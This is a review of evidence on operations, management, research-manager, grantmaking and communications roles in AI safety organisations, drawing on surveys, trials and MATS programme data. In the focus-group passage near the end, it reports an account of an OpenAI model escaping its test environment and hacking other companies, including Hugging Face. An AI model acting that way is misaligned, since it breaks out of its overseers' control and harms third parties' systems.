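The largest surveys come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which US funding agencies and universities try to reduce the paperwork attached to federal grants. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports answers from 13,453 scientists who led federally funded projects. On average, they estimated that meeting requirements took 42% of their research time on those projects.

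| Activity | Share of research time on federal projects |
| --- | --- |
| Active research | 57.7% |
| Writing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% |
| Writing reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% |

The figure was about the same in the first survey, in 2005. By 2018 it had risen to 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, according to *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025).

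These are estimates from memory, and only 26% of the scientists approached in 2012 replied. Those frustrated by paperwork probably had more reason to reply. The total also counts all proposal writing as time lost, although writing a good proposal involves planning the research. Excluding proposals, the load is about 27%.

Schneider and colleagues also asked scientists how much time they would save with more administrative help. The average answer was about four hours a week, which would cut the load from 42% to about 31% and raise active research time by nearly a fifth. Scientists with the heaviest loads expected to save up to six hours. These figures are the scientists' own expectations, and nobody tested them by giving some scientists an assistant and comparing their weeks with everyone else's.

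### Whether support staff raise output

Garrido, Trowbridge and Tamura (2019), three experienced research administrators, write in *Ten simple rules for providing optimal administrative support to research teams* that proper support can have a "remarkable impact" on scientific productivity. Studies comparing researchers with more and less support have produced mixed results.

*Crossing the hurdle* (2013) compared university departments and found that researchers in those with more technical and administrative staff per researcher produced more and were less likely to produce nothing. The staff included laboratory technicians who take part in the research, so the result isn't purely about administration. Successful departments may also have more staff because they can afford them.

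A survey of trainee surgeons, *Factors Associated With Research Productivity Among Canadian Plastic Surgery Residents*, found no link between research output and access to research assistants, coordinators or statistical help. Protected research time made no measurable difference either, though trainees who spent more hours a week on research published more. In interviews, trainees described bureaucratic delays as a major obstacle and said free time was most useful in long, continuous stretches at the right stage of a project. Trainee surgeons do research around a clinical job, so they may be less able than full-time researchers to use the help they have.

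The COVID-19 pandemic temporarily reduced administrative support for scientists. In *Impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists’ productivity*, many scientists blamed slower administration for delays in recruiting staff, approving budgets and applying for grants. Laboratories were closing and rules were changing at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the delay was caused by reduced support.

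Administrators can create work as well as remove it. The US National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) describes universities that hire large administrative workforces to manage the risk of breaking federal rules. Researchers then spend more time on the university's internal processes. Universities often read rules as strictly as possible, even when a looser reading would be legal. *The post-award effort of managing and reporting on funded research*, a literature review, cites a publication that describes how stereotyping and poor communication between researchers and administrators make more work for both.

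Universities have hired more administrators while their scientists' reported administrative load stayed level or rose slightly. The new staff may still have helped, since the load might have grown much faster without them. Of the federal research rules that agencies had introduced or substantially changed since 1991, 62% dated from 2014 to 2024.

Relief from paperwork could also make research jobs more attractive. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates that raising the average US researcher's salary from the 10th to the 90th percentile would make the job about 60% more attractive to them, while an equivalent increase in administrative duties would make it about 20% less attractive. AI risk nonprofits can't match the pay at AI companies, so a light administrative load might help them recruit and keep researchers, even if it did little for output.

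### The trial in Indian textile plants

The best evidence that management itself raises output comes from a randomised trial near Mumbai, first reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013). The trial involved 17 family-owned cotton weaving firms with about 270 employees each. Consultants assessed plants at all 17 and recommended changes. At 11 firms, chosen at random, they then spent four more months helping managers adopt as many as possible of 38 standard practices, such as recording defects by type, maintaining looms before they broke and reviewing quality every day.

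The plants that got the extra help produced 9.4% more than the others. Their productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, materials and equipment, rose by about 17% in the first year. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, attributes much of the gain to fewer defects. Before the trial, 19% of the plants' workers spent their time checking and mending faulty cloth, and the new practices cut defects by about half. Annual profit rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant.

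The researchers chose at random which firms got the help, so better firms can't have selected themselves into the treatment group. But firms did choose whether to join the trial, and only 17 of the 66 manufacturers offered places accepted (Harvard Business Review, 2012). Those 17 may have been unusually badly run or unusually willing to change. The sample is also small enough that a few odd firms could shift the results. However, the comparison plants got a month of free diagnosis and improved a little, so the trial may understate what the whole package did.

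When the researchers went back in 2017, they found that the treated plants were using 46% of the practices, down from 60% after the trial but up from 25% before it (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). The comparison plants were using 32%, down from 40% after the trial but up from 28% before it. Treated firms ran about 50% more looms per worker than expected based on the comparison firms. The researchers inferred from this that each worker produced about 35% more, but they had no money to collect output data again.

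The reasons why practices lapsed are at least as relevant to a small nonprofit as the gains. In the treated plants, well over half of the lapses were due to the arrival of a new plant manager. Others happened because the directors had become too busy. Practices that took daily attention, such as meetings about defects, often disappeared, while preventive maintenance and systematic records of defects mostly survived. The directors also copied the new practices to their firms' other plants, where the consultants had never worked.

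### Good and poor supervisors

The textile trial changed procedures but kept the same managers. In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2012) studied the managers themselves, using four years of daily records on 23,878 workers and 1,940 supervisors at a large service company. The workers handled customer transactions on computers, which recorded their speed. Teams had about nine members, and workers changed supervisor several times a year, so the economists could check whether the same person worked faster under one supervisor than under another.

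Replacing a poor supervisor (at the 10th percentile) with a good one (at the 90th) raised a team's output by about 12 transactions an hour, slightly more than adding a tenth member would have. Workers with good supervisors were also less likely to leave the company. The benefit faded after a worker moved to another team, and about a quarter of it remained after a year.

Supervisors also benefited each worker less as teams grew. The estimated benefit per worker was inversely proportional to team size raised to the power 0.3, so doubling a team reduces each member's benefit by about 19% but raises the total by about 62%. This falls between a lecture, where extra listeners take nothing from the others, and private tutoring, where each new student reduces everyone else's share. If research works the same way, the usual multiplier argument, in which a manager makes each researcher 10% more productive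 regardless of team size, overstates a manager's effect on large teams and understates it on small ones.

The paper's best-known figure, that the average supervisor is worth 1.75 workers, is less certain because it depends on an assumption. Every team at the company had a supervisor, so the researchers could compare supervisors with one another but not with having no supervisor. To get an absolute figure, Lazear and colleagues assumed that a supervisor at the 10th percentile was worth as much as a worker at the 90th, because companies tend to promote their best workers.

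The main threat to the rest of the study is that the company didn't assign workers to supervisors at random. If the best workers tended to get the best supervisors, some of the workers' ability could look like good supervision. Lazear and colleagues adjusted for each worker's ability, tested for this kind of sorting, and found only a little. They couldn't find out how the good supervisors made their workers more productive. In this company, supervisors mostly taught and motivated people, and had little to do with hiring or deciding who did what.

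### Management in university departments

In *Herding cats?*, McCormack, Propper and Smith (2013) studied British universities, a setting closer to research than cloth or customer transactions. In summer 2012 their interviewers telephoned the heads of 191 academic departments in computer science, psychology, business and English, and 57 university human resources offices. They scored each department and office on 17 practices without telling the interviewees, then compared the scores with published rankings.

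A university department whose management score was one standard deviation above average, ahead of about five in six departments, ranked about 2.5 places higher for research than one with an average score. The comparison allowed for the type of university, how much money it had and the department's earlier ranking.

Practices for attracting, rewarding, promoting and keeping good staff had the strongest link with results. Departments with clear, regularly reviewed processes for developing research and mentoring junior staff also ranked higher for research, but by less. Setting targets and monitoring performance had no positive link with results, and neither did the quality of the central human resources office. Departments scored lower on rewarding and keeping staff when the university made those decisions centrally, though few heads answered that question.

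McCormack and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. A department with a strong reputation finds it easier to attract and keep good people, so success may produce a high management score. The research rankings also dated from 2008, four years before the interviews, so only practices already in place by then could have affected them.

Most of these heads were academics who managed part-time. In the most research-intensive universities, only 19% managed full-time. Across the sample, full-time heads scored lower than part-time ones, perhaps because weaker managers need longer to do the job. The study is therefore better evidence for giving research leaders time and authority to manage than for hiring a separate manager.

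### What carries over to a team of 10 to 80 researchers

The findings on saved research time are the easiest to apply to AI risk organisations, but many of these organisations have less time to save than an American university. Independent nonprofits seldom run clinical trials or keep laboratory animals, and their directors often raise the money. If MIRI's researchers did spend more than 95% of their time on research, an extra administrator could have added very little. The surveys apply much better to university groups. In 2012, even the 6% of scientists with the lightest administrative requirements estimated that they lost 31% of their research time, largely to proposals and reports.

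Where researchers have a real administrative load, the benefit of taking it over should grow roughly in line with their number. Four hours a week each adds up to one full working week across ten researchers, or eight across 80. An organisation of 80 is also more likely to have staff who write procedures for everyone else to follow, as universities do. It could check whether a new operations hire reduces the load by asking researchers to record their administrative hours for a fortnight before the hire and again six months later.

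Saving a researcher an hour doesn't always add an hour of useful research. If the Canadian trainees are right about the value of continuous time, an operations manager helps more by taking over a whole hiring round than by saving each researcher ten minutes a day on expenses. The researchers also need worthwhile work to do in the time saved.

The textile plants' 17% doesn't apply to research teams. The plants' managers could walk around the factory, count the faulty pieces and fix the cause. Failed experiments aren't comparable to faulty pieces, because researchers learn from some failures and can't avoid others. But research teams also have waste, such as computing jobs that crash overnight unnoticed, data that nobody can find once its owner has left, and finished results that sit unpublished for months. A manager with little scientific training could reduce all of these. The benefit depends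 on how much waste there is, and a team of ten that shares a room may have very little.

The finding about lapsed practices probably does apply to AI risk organisations. In an organisation of 15 people, one person often runs all the operations, and the leader is the only other person who knows how things work. If plants with hundreds of employees dropped good practices when one manager left, a small nonprofit should expect to lose more. This is a reason to write procedures down, to prefer ones that need little daily attention, and to look for operations staff who are likely to stay.

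The results on supervisors probably apply best to junior researchers, who still need teaching and encouragement. Lazear and colleagues mention academia as one of a few industries where the boss may matter less, because workers there have so much control over their work. An experienced researcher at an AI risk organisation is in much the same position.

None of these studies tested whether managers can choose better research projects. The service company's supervisors didn't choose the work, the consultants changed how the plants made cloth rather than which cloth they made, and the university survey scored procedures. For research, this choice may matter more than everything else, since a well-run project on a useless question is worth very little. A manager with good judgement could therefore add far more than the service company's supervisors did, while one with poor judgement and enough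 authority could waste a year of ten people's work. Most non-research staff don't have this authority, so they usually influence the choice of projects indirectly, through whom they help to hire or what they tell the leader.

Good managers are also harder to identify when nobody can measure output. The service company's supervisors in the bottom 10% were more than twice as likely to leave as the rest, presumably in part because the company could see how their teams were doing. A research organisation may wait years to learn whether a project mattered, so it could keep a poor manager for a long time or lose a good one without noticing. Counting papers instead would be risky, because people would write more papers whether or not the research mattered. Targets had no benefit in British universities, which is weak evidence of this risk.

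The same British study gives some support to spending management effort on recruiting and keeping good researchers. The link it found was mainly with how departments handled recruitment and promotion, and the quality of the central office made no measurable difference. A recruiting lead who works closely with the research leaders is therefore probably a better choice than a separate human resources department. FHI's history also fits the case for recruiting and keeping researchers, since its research shrank when it could no longer hire or renew contracts.

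The textile trial would be hard to repeat in AI risk organisations. Suppose an organisation of 80 people has eight teams and gives managers to four of them, chosen at random. If the output of similar teams typically varies by 50% either side of the average, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 35 percentage points. The trial couldn't reliably detect a real gain of 10%, even if everyone agreed on how to measure output.

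Cobey, Galipeau and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the utility of an institutional publications officer*, surveyed researchers at five institutions in Ottawa before and after a new publications officer began advising researchers at two of the institutions. The survey covered what researchers knew and thought about publishing, not how much or how well they published. If several AI risk organisations agreed to hire operations staff a few months apart, they could run a small study with the same design to track administrative hours or the time from finished result to publication.

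## Research managers, training programmes and the growth of the field

The supervisors at the service company could only make existing workers faster. Non-research staff in AI safety also affect how many researchers there are, because they run the fellowships through which most researchers enter the field and decide which projects get grants. Research managers do some work that makes existing researchers faster and some that increases their number, and MATS has asked the people they help to estimate how much difference that help makes.

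### Twelve weeks with a research manager

A fellow usually has a mentor, who directs the science, and a research manager, who handles most of the rest. By default, a MATS mentor meets each fellow for 30 minutes a week and they discuss only the research, according to *What I like about MATS and Research Management*. GovAI divides the work similarly. Its advert *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* gives supervisors the main responsibility for feedback on the work, while the manager makes sure that fellows set clear goals and get help with their projects and job search. Programmes differ in length and timetable, but a fellowship of about 12 weeks runs roughly as follows.

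Some managers start work before the fellow arrives. Räuker and Futerman describe a 2023 fellowship in Cambridge, run by the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), that accepted people who had no mentor yet. ERA's managers helped find mentors and worked on each fellow's proposal. They spent one to three hours meeting each fellow and another hour or two reading, mostly to clarify the project's theory of change (the steps by which it is supposed to reduce risk).

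In the first two or three weeks, the fellow and mentor agree on the project's scope. The research manager asks practical questions, such as who else should be involved, what would count as success, when the work is due and where the fellow can get help. The answers are most useful if the project later fails, because a fellow who has written down its assumptions can see which one was wrong and start again from there.

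The manager also meets the fellow every week from the start. ERA's agenda for week 2 covered the midpoint presentation, how the fellow's goals had changed and what they would deliver by the following week. Setting weekly goals exposes bad plans early. ERA gives the example of a fellow who plans to use code from a software library that doesn't contain it.

MATS tried its version of research management in autumn 2023 with one mentor, Ethan Perez. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, a manager asked each of Perez's fellows every week how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether they needed more computing power, and whether they had feedback for Perez. The manager then sent Perez a summary. Perez said the notes gave him "almost all of the value" of his own check-ins, and MATS replaced its optional coaching sessions with this system.

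Halfway through, in about week 6, MATS fellows have had to submit a research plan, and managers have run a workshop to help them write it. Fellows also tend to get stuck in the middle weeks. A manager might set up cloud computing for one fellow and settle an argument between two others. In *About my Job*, an account of working in London in 2025, a MATS manager finds it easier to support people than to push back on their research, and warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments.

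Towards the end of the programme, the manager reads drafts and helps the fellow practise a talk or prepare a poster. The manager may also review job and grant applications, hold mock interviews and introduce the fellow to researchers or employers. Some fellows then continue for several months with less attention from their mentors. MATS reported that research management was more helpful during a four-month extension in 2024 than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved.

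ERA managers' estimates for meetings, preparation, feedback and informal conversation add up to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours per fellow per week. The London manager's figures come to about 1.5 hours, a third of it in the meeting and the rest in follow-up. At that rate, a GovAI manager with 10 to 15 fellows would spend 15 to 22 hours a week on them. At ERA's upper figure, 15 fellows would take more than 67 hours, so a manager with that many fellows can't give each of them that much time.

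### How much of the mentor's time this saves

MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 cohort at the end of ten weeks. Of the 63 fellows, 56 replied, and about 15 mentors answered the questions about research management.

| Research management at MATS, winter 2023–24 | Fellows | Mentors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 (mean) | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Extra work accomplished (median) | 10% | 10% |
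| Productive hours gained in ten weeks (median) | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained in ten weeks (mean) | 21 | 8.9 |
| Grant they would have valued equally (median) | $1,000 | $3,000 |

Four hours in ten weeks is 24 minutes a week, which is surprisingly little for a job that people often justify by the mentor time it saves. This is probably because mentors wouldn't have done most of the work anyway. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the same value, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. The manager saves mentors some time on tasks like explaining what a MATS report should look like, but mostly gives fellows help they would otherwise not have had.

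Fellows may also tell a manager things they wouldn't tell a mentor. The mentor's opinion affects whether fellows can continue in the programme, which gives them a reason to hide problems from the mentor. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after the manager said the fellows would prefer it. Another said the manager's weekly meetings had brought up small doubts and problems that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all.

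Rocket and colleagues argue that research management could also let each mentor take on more fellows. The effect is small on their own figures. The median fellow reported about two hours a week of the mentor's time, so 24 minutes is a fifth of what another fellow would need. The mentors may also have been too busy to take on anyone else, since 95% said an additional fellow would have taken away from their own projects.

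The fellows' estimates are hard to reconcile. The median fellow reported gaining ten hours, which is 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks, but also reported accomplishing 10% more. A fellow whose manager talked them out of a bad experiment might gain few hours and still achieve much more, but people may simply have guessed. If managers spent 1.5 hours a week on each fellow, as the London manager did, they put in 15 hours for a median gain of ten. The mean gain was higher because some fellows benefited a great deal.

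Some researchers got little out of having a research manager. One experienced researcher working alone didn't need help to stay on track. At ERA, some fellows thought their managers were too junior, and most found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their research with mentors. ERA's survey was anonymous, but Räuker and Futerman suspected that the most critical fellows hadn't replied. A manager can also do harm. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* describes a technical manager in London who annoys the team by wanting a message from each member every morning and evening, plus a slideshow for the weekly meeting.

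### The growth of MATS

MATS began as a side project of students connected with a Stanford initiative on existential risk. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | About 3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | About 120 | About 100 | 1.2 |

The figures for summer 2025 come from MATS's *Naci Cankaya*, a profile of a former fellow, and those for summer 2026 from MATS's analysis of its alumni. Some mentors share fellows, so the last column is only a rough guide. But MATS seems to have grown by finding more mentors, which is mainly a job for programme staff, rather than by having each mentor supervise more people. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, and somebody had to judge their research plans and ability to supervise.

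MATS has 28 research managers, roughly one for every four fellows in a cohort, though they also support people in the extension and some mainly manage other managers. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, which could raise the annual number of fellows by half without making any cohort larger, if enough mentors are willing to mentor for part of another season.

Growth doesn't seem to have lowered the standard of fellows so far. MATS (2026) found that mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026. However, new mentors may be easier to impress than old ones, which could hide a decline in quality.

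### What happened to the fellows

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni have gone on to work on AI safety and that 10% have founded an organisation in the field. It counts more than 30 initiatives founded by its alumni, including Apollo Research. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek warns that MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows more successfully than other programmes do. A separate review of several programmes also arrived at around 80%, but its author gave several reasons to distrust the number.

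Results for one group were less impressive. Five months after the 2024 extension, MATS reached 18 of its 36 fellows. Of these, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and three (17%) had no job. Many of those working on safety were doing independent research, which usually depends on short grants, although almost all the fellows had hoped to join an established safety organisation. MATS called the three cases of unemployment a partial failure of its preparation for the end of the programme, and planned for research managers to do more career coaching.

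None of these figures isolates the effect of the managers. MATS accepted about 120 of 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, and people who can get in would often have done well without the programme. Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 24% said they would otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. They could choose more than one answer, so up to 37% would have been doing similar work anyway.

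The programme also gives fellows a mentor, colleagues, an office, housing, computing power and a well-known name on their CV. MATS reports that 82% of earlier alumni called their peers a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, and 72% said the same of mentorship. In the winter survey, the median fellow called research management a small part of the value. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had caused their later success, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and only 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. The respondents were mostly the more engaged and successful alumni. A good manager may have contributed to the skills and connections without getting the credit, so the figure of 13 probably understates managers' influence.

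MATS could estimate the effect of the whole programme fairly cheaply by comparing, after two years, the careers of people who just got in with those of people who just missed out, such as the roughly 63 it put on a waiting list in summer 2026. The two groups are probably much alike, because MATS's own analysis suggests that applications are a poor guide to who will do best. Applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and a coding test that helped to predict who got in didn't predict those ratings at all. To learn what the managers add, MATS would have to vary their help, for instance by giving half the fellows, chosen at random, a meeting every fortnight instead of every week.

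### Programme staff and university groups

Much of the field's recruiting happens in university student groups, before anyone applies for a fellowship. In January 2026, Kairos supported these groups and ran SPAR with only three staff. A team this small can support many groups because students do nearly all the work on campus, such as booking rooms, leading reading groups and persuading friends to come. Kairos trains and advises the organisers through Pathfinder, so a good piece of advice can reach every group.

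The weakness of this arrangement is that student organisers graduate. A group with an excellent leader can fall apart a year later, much as the Indian textile plants dropped good practices when a new manager arrived. Kairos therefore has to train new organisers constantly, and helping a group write down how it works may do more for it than another guest speaker.

Organisers would be natural recruits for programme work, but Zurek notes that most study computer science or something similar and so also qualify for research posts, which usually pay better. Kairos and Constellation think that capable junior people take research fellowships because the path is clear, then become full-time researchers even when other work would suit them better. If so, the fellowships add researchers but also draw some people away from the jobs that would let the field employ more of them. Zurek says Kairos's efforts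 have led more organisers to consider field-building as a career.

### Grantmakers

The field also needs grantmakers to decide which organisations and fellowships get money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 of them, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and similar posts would raise the number to perhaps 70 to 90. The smaller group directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker.

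The largest funder's figures are in the same range. According to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, six people handled about $150 million a year in technical safety research grants in late 2025, or about $25 million each, and that team had tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving said the division's leaders had become an increasingly important constraint as its grants grew, and it was hiring chiefs of staff to help them.

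Besides accepting or rejecting applications, grantmakers may suggest a bigger budget, a different plan or a key hire. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising organisations and introducing people to each other. The most demanding part is what funders call active grantmaking, in which a grantmaker identifies something that nobody is doing, describes an organisation that would do it, looks for a founder and persuades that person to take the money. Coefficient Giving says this takes much more staff time than judging applications, but that most of the activities it would like to fund attract no promising applications. Its examples include technology for checking compliance with international AI treaties and better systems for reporting AI incidents.

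Hazell regularly saw apparently good proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to examine them. His best-known example of a successful small grant is MATS, which received its first $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019. He admits that he selected a success and that he can't discuss many of the others.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. How much this adds to the field depends on what would have been granted without the hire. If colleagues would have approved $20 million of those grants in the same year, the new hire adds $10 million, and some of that might have been granted later anyway. Coefficient Giving replies that it often ends hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned for, and that the money then usually sits in an account for another year.

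Several readers doubted that there was a shortage. One named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions with temporary grantmakers who work for a month or two. The leader of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team answered that such organisations might want money from other funders, might not use more money well enough, or might be waiting for staff to review them. He also expected his new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which takes more time and knowledge than responding to applications.

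Another reader divided about 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. With ten people in a typical organisation, that would be about three grants each, which doesn't sound like much. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the number should include everyone who could work on AI safety if they had funding. The reader wasn't convinced, arguing that by that definition the field could never have enough grantmakers.

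The case for a shortage is therefore strongest for active grantmaking. Funders could clear much of the queue of ordinary applications by investigating less thoroughly or using part-time reviewers, and one commenter had the impression that investigations had already become less thorough over the past year. Finding someone to start a new organisation is harder to speed up. Coefficient Giving hires grantmakers straight from university, but it can take only so many before it needs more experienced people to manage them.

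### Whether the field can absorb more people

With this much recruiting, some people may finish their training and find no job. At the growth rate McAleese found, the field adds roughly 125 technical posts a year, while research fellowship programmes expected to take at least 2,000 people in 2026. This comparison probably overstates the shortage of jobs, because some people do two or three fellowships, some go back to their degrees, and the count of posts is probably too low. But even if the field added five times as many posts, there would be more than three fellowship places for each one.

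Supervision is also scarce, and research managers can provide only part of it. A mentor who takes on another fellow does less research, so expanding a programme can reduce the field's output this year, though it may increase it later. This trade-off is less attractive to people who expect powerful AI very soon.

People who favour growth can reply that some newcomers create jobs for others. If 10% of MATS alumni start organisations and each organisation eventually employs ten people, 100 alumni produce 100 jobs. That depends on grantmakers or investors funding the jobs and on the founders being able to manage, so funding and management need to grow along with fellowships.

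Trained researchers without a post could also supervise the next cohort. One researcher who managed six groups of fellows in the winter of 2025–26 recommends a three-month contract as a research manager to people who have published but not yet found a full-time job. By this account, someone who manages five groups sees how five mentors work and gets to know 15 to 20 fellows, while a fellow sees one project. The researcher admits to stressing the advantages, and says that managers make no progress on their own research and can find the work emotionally tiring. 80,000 Hours reports that research managers are scarce partly because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. The idea is still attractive because a short contract would be a smaller commitment for them than a change of career. But programmes would lose experienced managers every three months, and the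 contracts would not ease the shortage of senior scientists.

A more serious objection is that the field may train people who go on to speed up AI development. Safety work and AI development require much the same skills, and AI companies pay far more than nonprofits. Of the 18 fellows MATS reached after the 2024 extension, one had joined a leading AI company in a technical job that wasn't about safety. Grants can have the same effect. A reader of Coefficient Giving's advert thought its early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and wanted the funder to study what had gone wrong before hiring more people.

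However, many of these people would have worked in the technology industry anyway. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 21% said they would otherwise have been at a technology company doing work unrelated to alignment, and one participant thought they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab. If a programme moves ten such people into safety research and one later returns to ordinary AI development, AI development still has nine fewer people. The net effect is worse for a programme that teaches machine learning to philosophers or biologists, who would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI development. The effect also depends on whether safety work inside AI companies slows them down or helps them sell better products, which can't be determined from alumni's job titles.

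## Audience figures and experiments on communications work

Many of the people who will decide how to govern AI are outside the AI risk field, and communications staff try to reach them. They make research usable by officials and other researchers, for example by turning a 60-page paper into a two-page brief. They answer journalists' questions, offer them stories and correct mistakes in the press. They also try to persuade the public through videos, books, open letters and advertising.

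Audience size matters much less for briefing than for public persuasion, because a brief with five readers can have more effect than a video with five million viewers if one of the five is drafting a law. A policy lead often does the briefing. The policy lead in BlueDot's composite job profiles has worked directly with government and turns technical research into memos. Most of the experiments and audience figures are about public persuasion, so there is least evidence on briefing, which may be the most valuable of the three jobs.

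### From a paper to the press

In 2023 some critics wanted people to stop discussing extinction and talk about AI's present harms. They included the editors of *Nature*, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article about arguments over AI risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the assumption that warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They found no consistent sign of this.

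The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, then issued a press release. It summarised the result in ordinary language and quoted both of them, with Gilardi adding that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The website Neuroscience News ran the same wording and credited it to Nathalie Huber, a press officer at the university. This case suggests how much a release can matter when an outlet has no time to read the paper.

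The release also states the findings more firmly than the paper does. It says that people stay aware of present threats when they read apocalyptic warnings. But in one of the three experiments, the warnings lowered people's rating of how much present harms matter by 0.42 points out of 10. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the next experiment found no similar drop. The release is a fair summary overall, but an official who relied on it would be more confident than the results justify.

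It isn't clear whether any official has used the result. That would have taken a different kind of work, which a senior professional hoping to enter the field described in an invented example. In it, a policy lead works out what a finding implies for government. The policy and communications leads write a briefing that semi-technical officials can follow, a lawyer drafts possible regulatory text, and the policy lead uses personal contacts to get a meeting. For Hoes and Gilardi's result, staff could use the briefing to advise a department planning a public information campaign that it can mention catastrophic risks without reducing concern about bias or job losses. A university press officer has little reason to write that briefing, so an AI risk organisation has to assign the work to someone.

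### Experiments on messages

The strongest evidence on public persuasion comes from randomised experiments. These show how much a good message could achieve, but they don't test the staff who write the messages.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people online in the US and the UK between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not vary between the groups. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could easily have been due to chance after statistical correction. Respondents still considered present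 harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, tested whole articles on 1,200 Americans. Some read an article about AI risk that was frightening, hopeful or a mixture of the two, and the rest read nothing. The frightening article raised the share who rated the risk as extremely high from 2% to 9%, and it raised support for a six-month pause in AI development more than the other articles did. All three articles raised support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, but the difference could have been chance. The study used only one article per emotion, so some other feature of the articles may explain the results. Johanna also warned that the dissertation had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

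*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey experiment that measured action as well as opinion among 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some respondents read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did so when given the link. An organisation that judges a campaign by what people say they will do could therefore overestimate the response more than tenfold.

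*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes. Its 1,063 American participants saw four messages at a time and chose which would most and least move them to act. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

This method makes people choose between messages, so it can't show whether the existential messages had any effect, since a message can lose every comparison and still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations with an interest in campaigning, and they had already argued that talk of extinction makes people defensive. Still, their ranking fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms than about existential risks.

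Focus groups give weaker evidence, but one set bears directly on whether events matter more than messages. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played a script to conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials as they listened. The script's reason for taking catastrophic risk seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment that summer and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the account had a sizable effect and horrified many participants.

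The firm had also changed other parts of the script and published no figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But most participants hadn't heard of the incident before the session, so although the event made the message persuasive, someone still had to tell them about it in words they could follow.

### How long the effects last

Johanna asked people for their views right after they read the article, and Hoes and Gilardi describe no later measurement. The closest evidence on how long any effect lasts comes from experiments on other topics.

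In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with an AI model, and between 36% and 42% of the effect on their attitudes remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had a longer follow-up and a more discouraging result. Expert human persuaders moved people's attitudes by 7.3 percentage points in written conversations, but when researchers contacted the same people 5 to 10 months later, 0.4 points remained, which is too little to distinguish from zero. If the 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement about jobs faded as fast, about a third of a point would be left by the following year.

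A campaign may do better than this because it can repeat its message, and a news event may remind people of what they heard. But a campaign may also do worse, because most public communication is more like a 200-word message than a conversation. In the British experiment, a conversation with the AI was at least 41% more persuasive than a message of that length.

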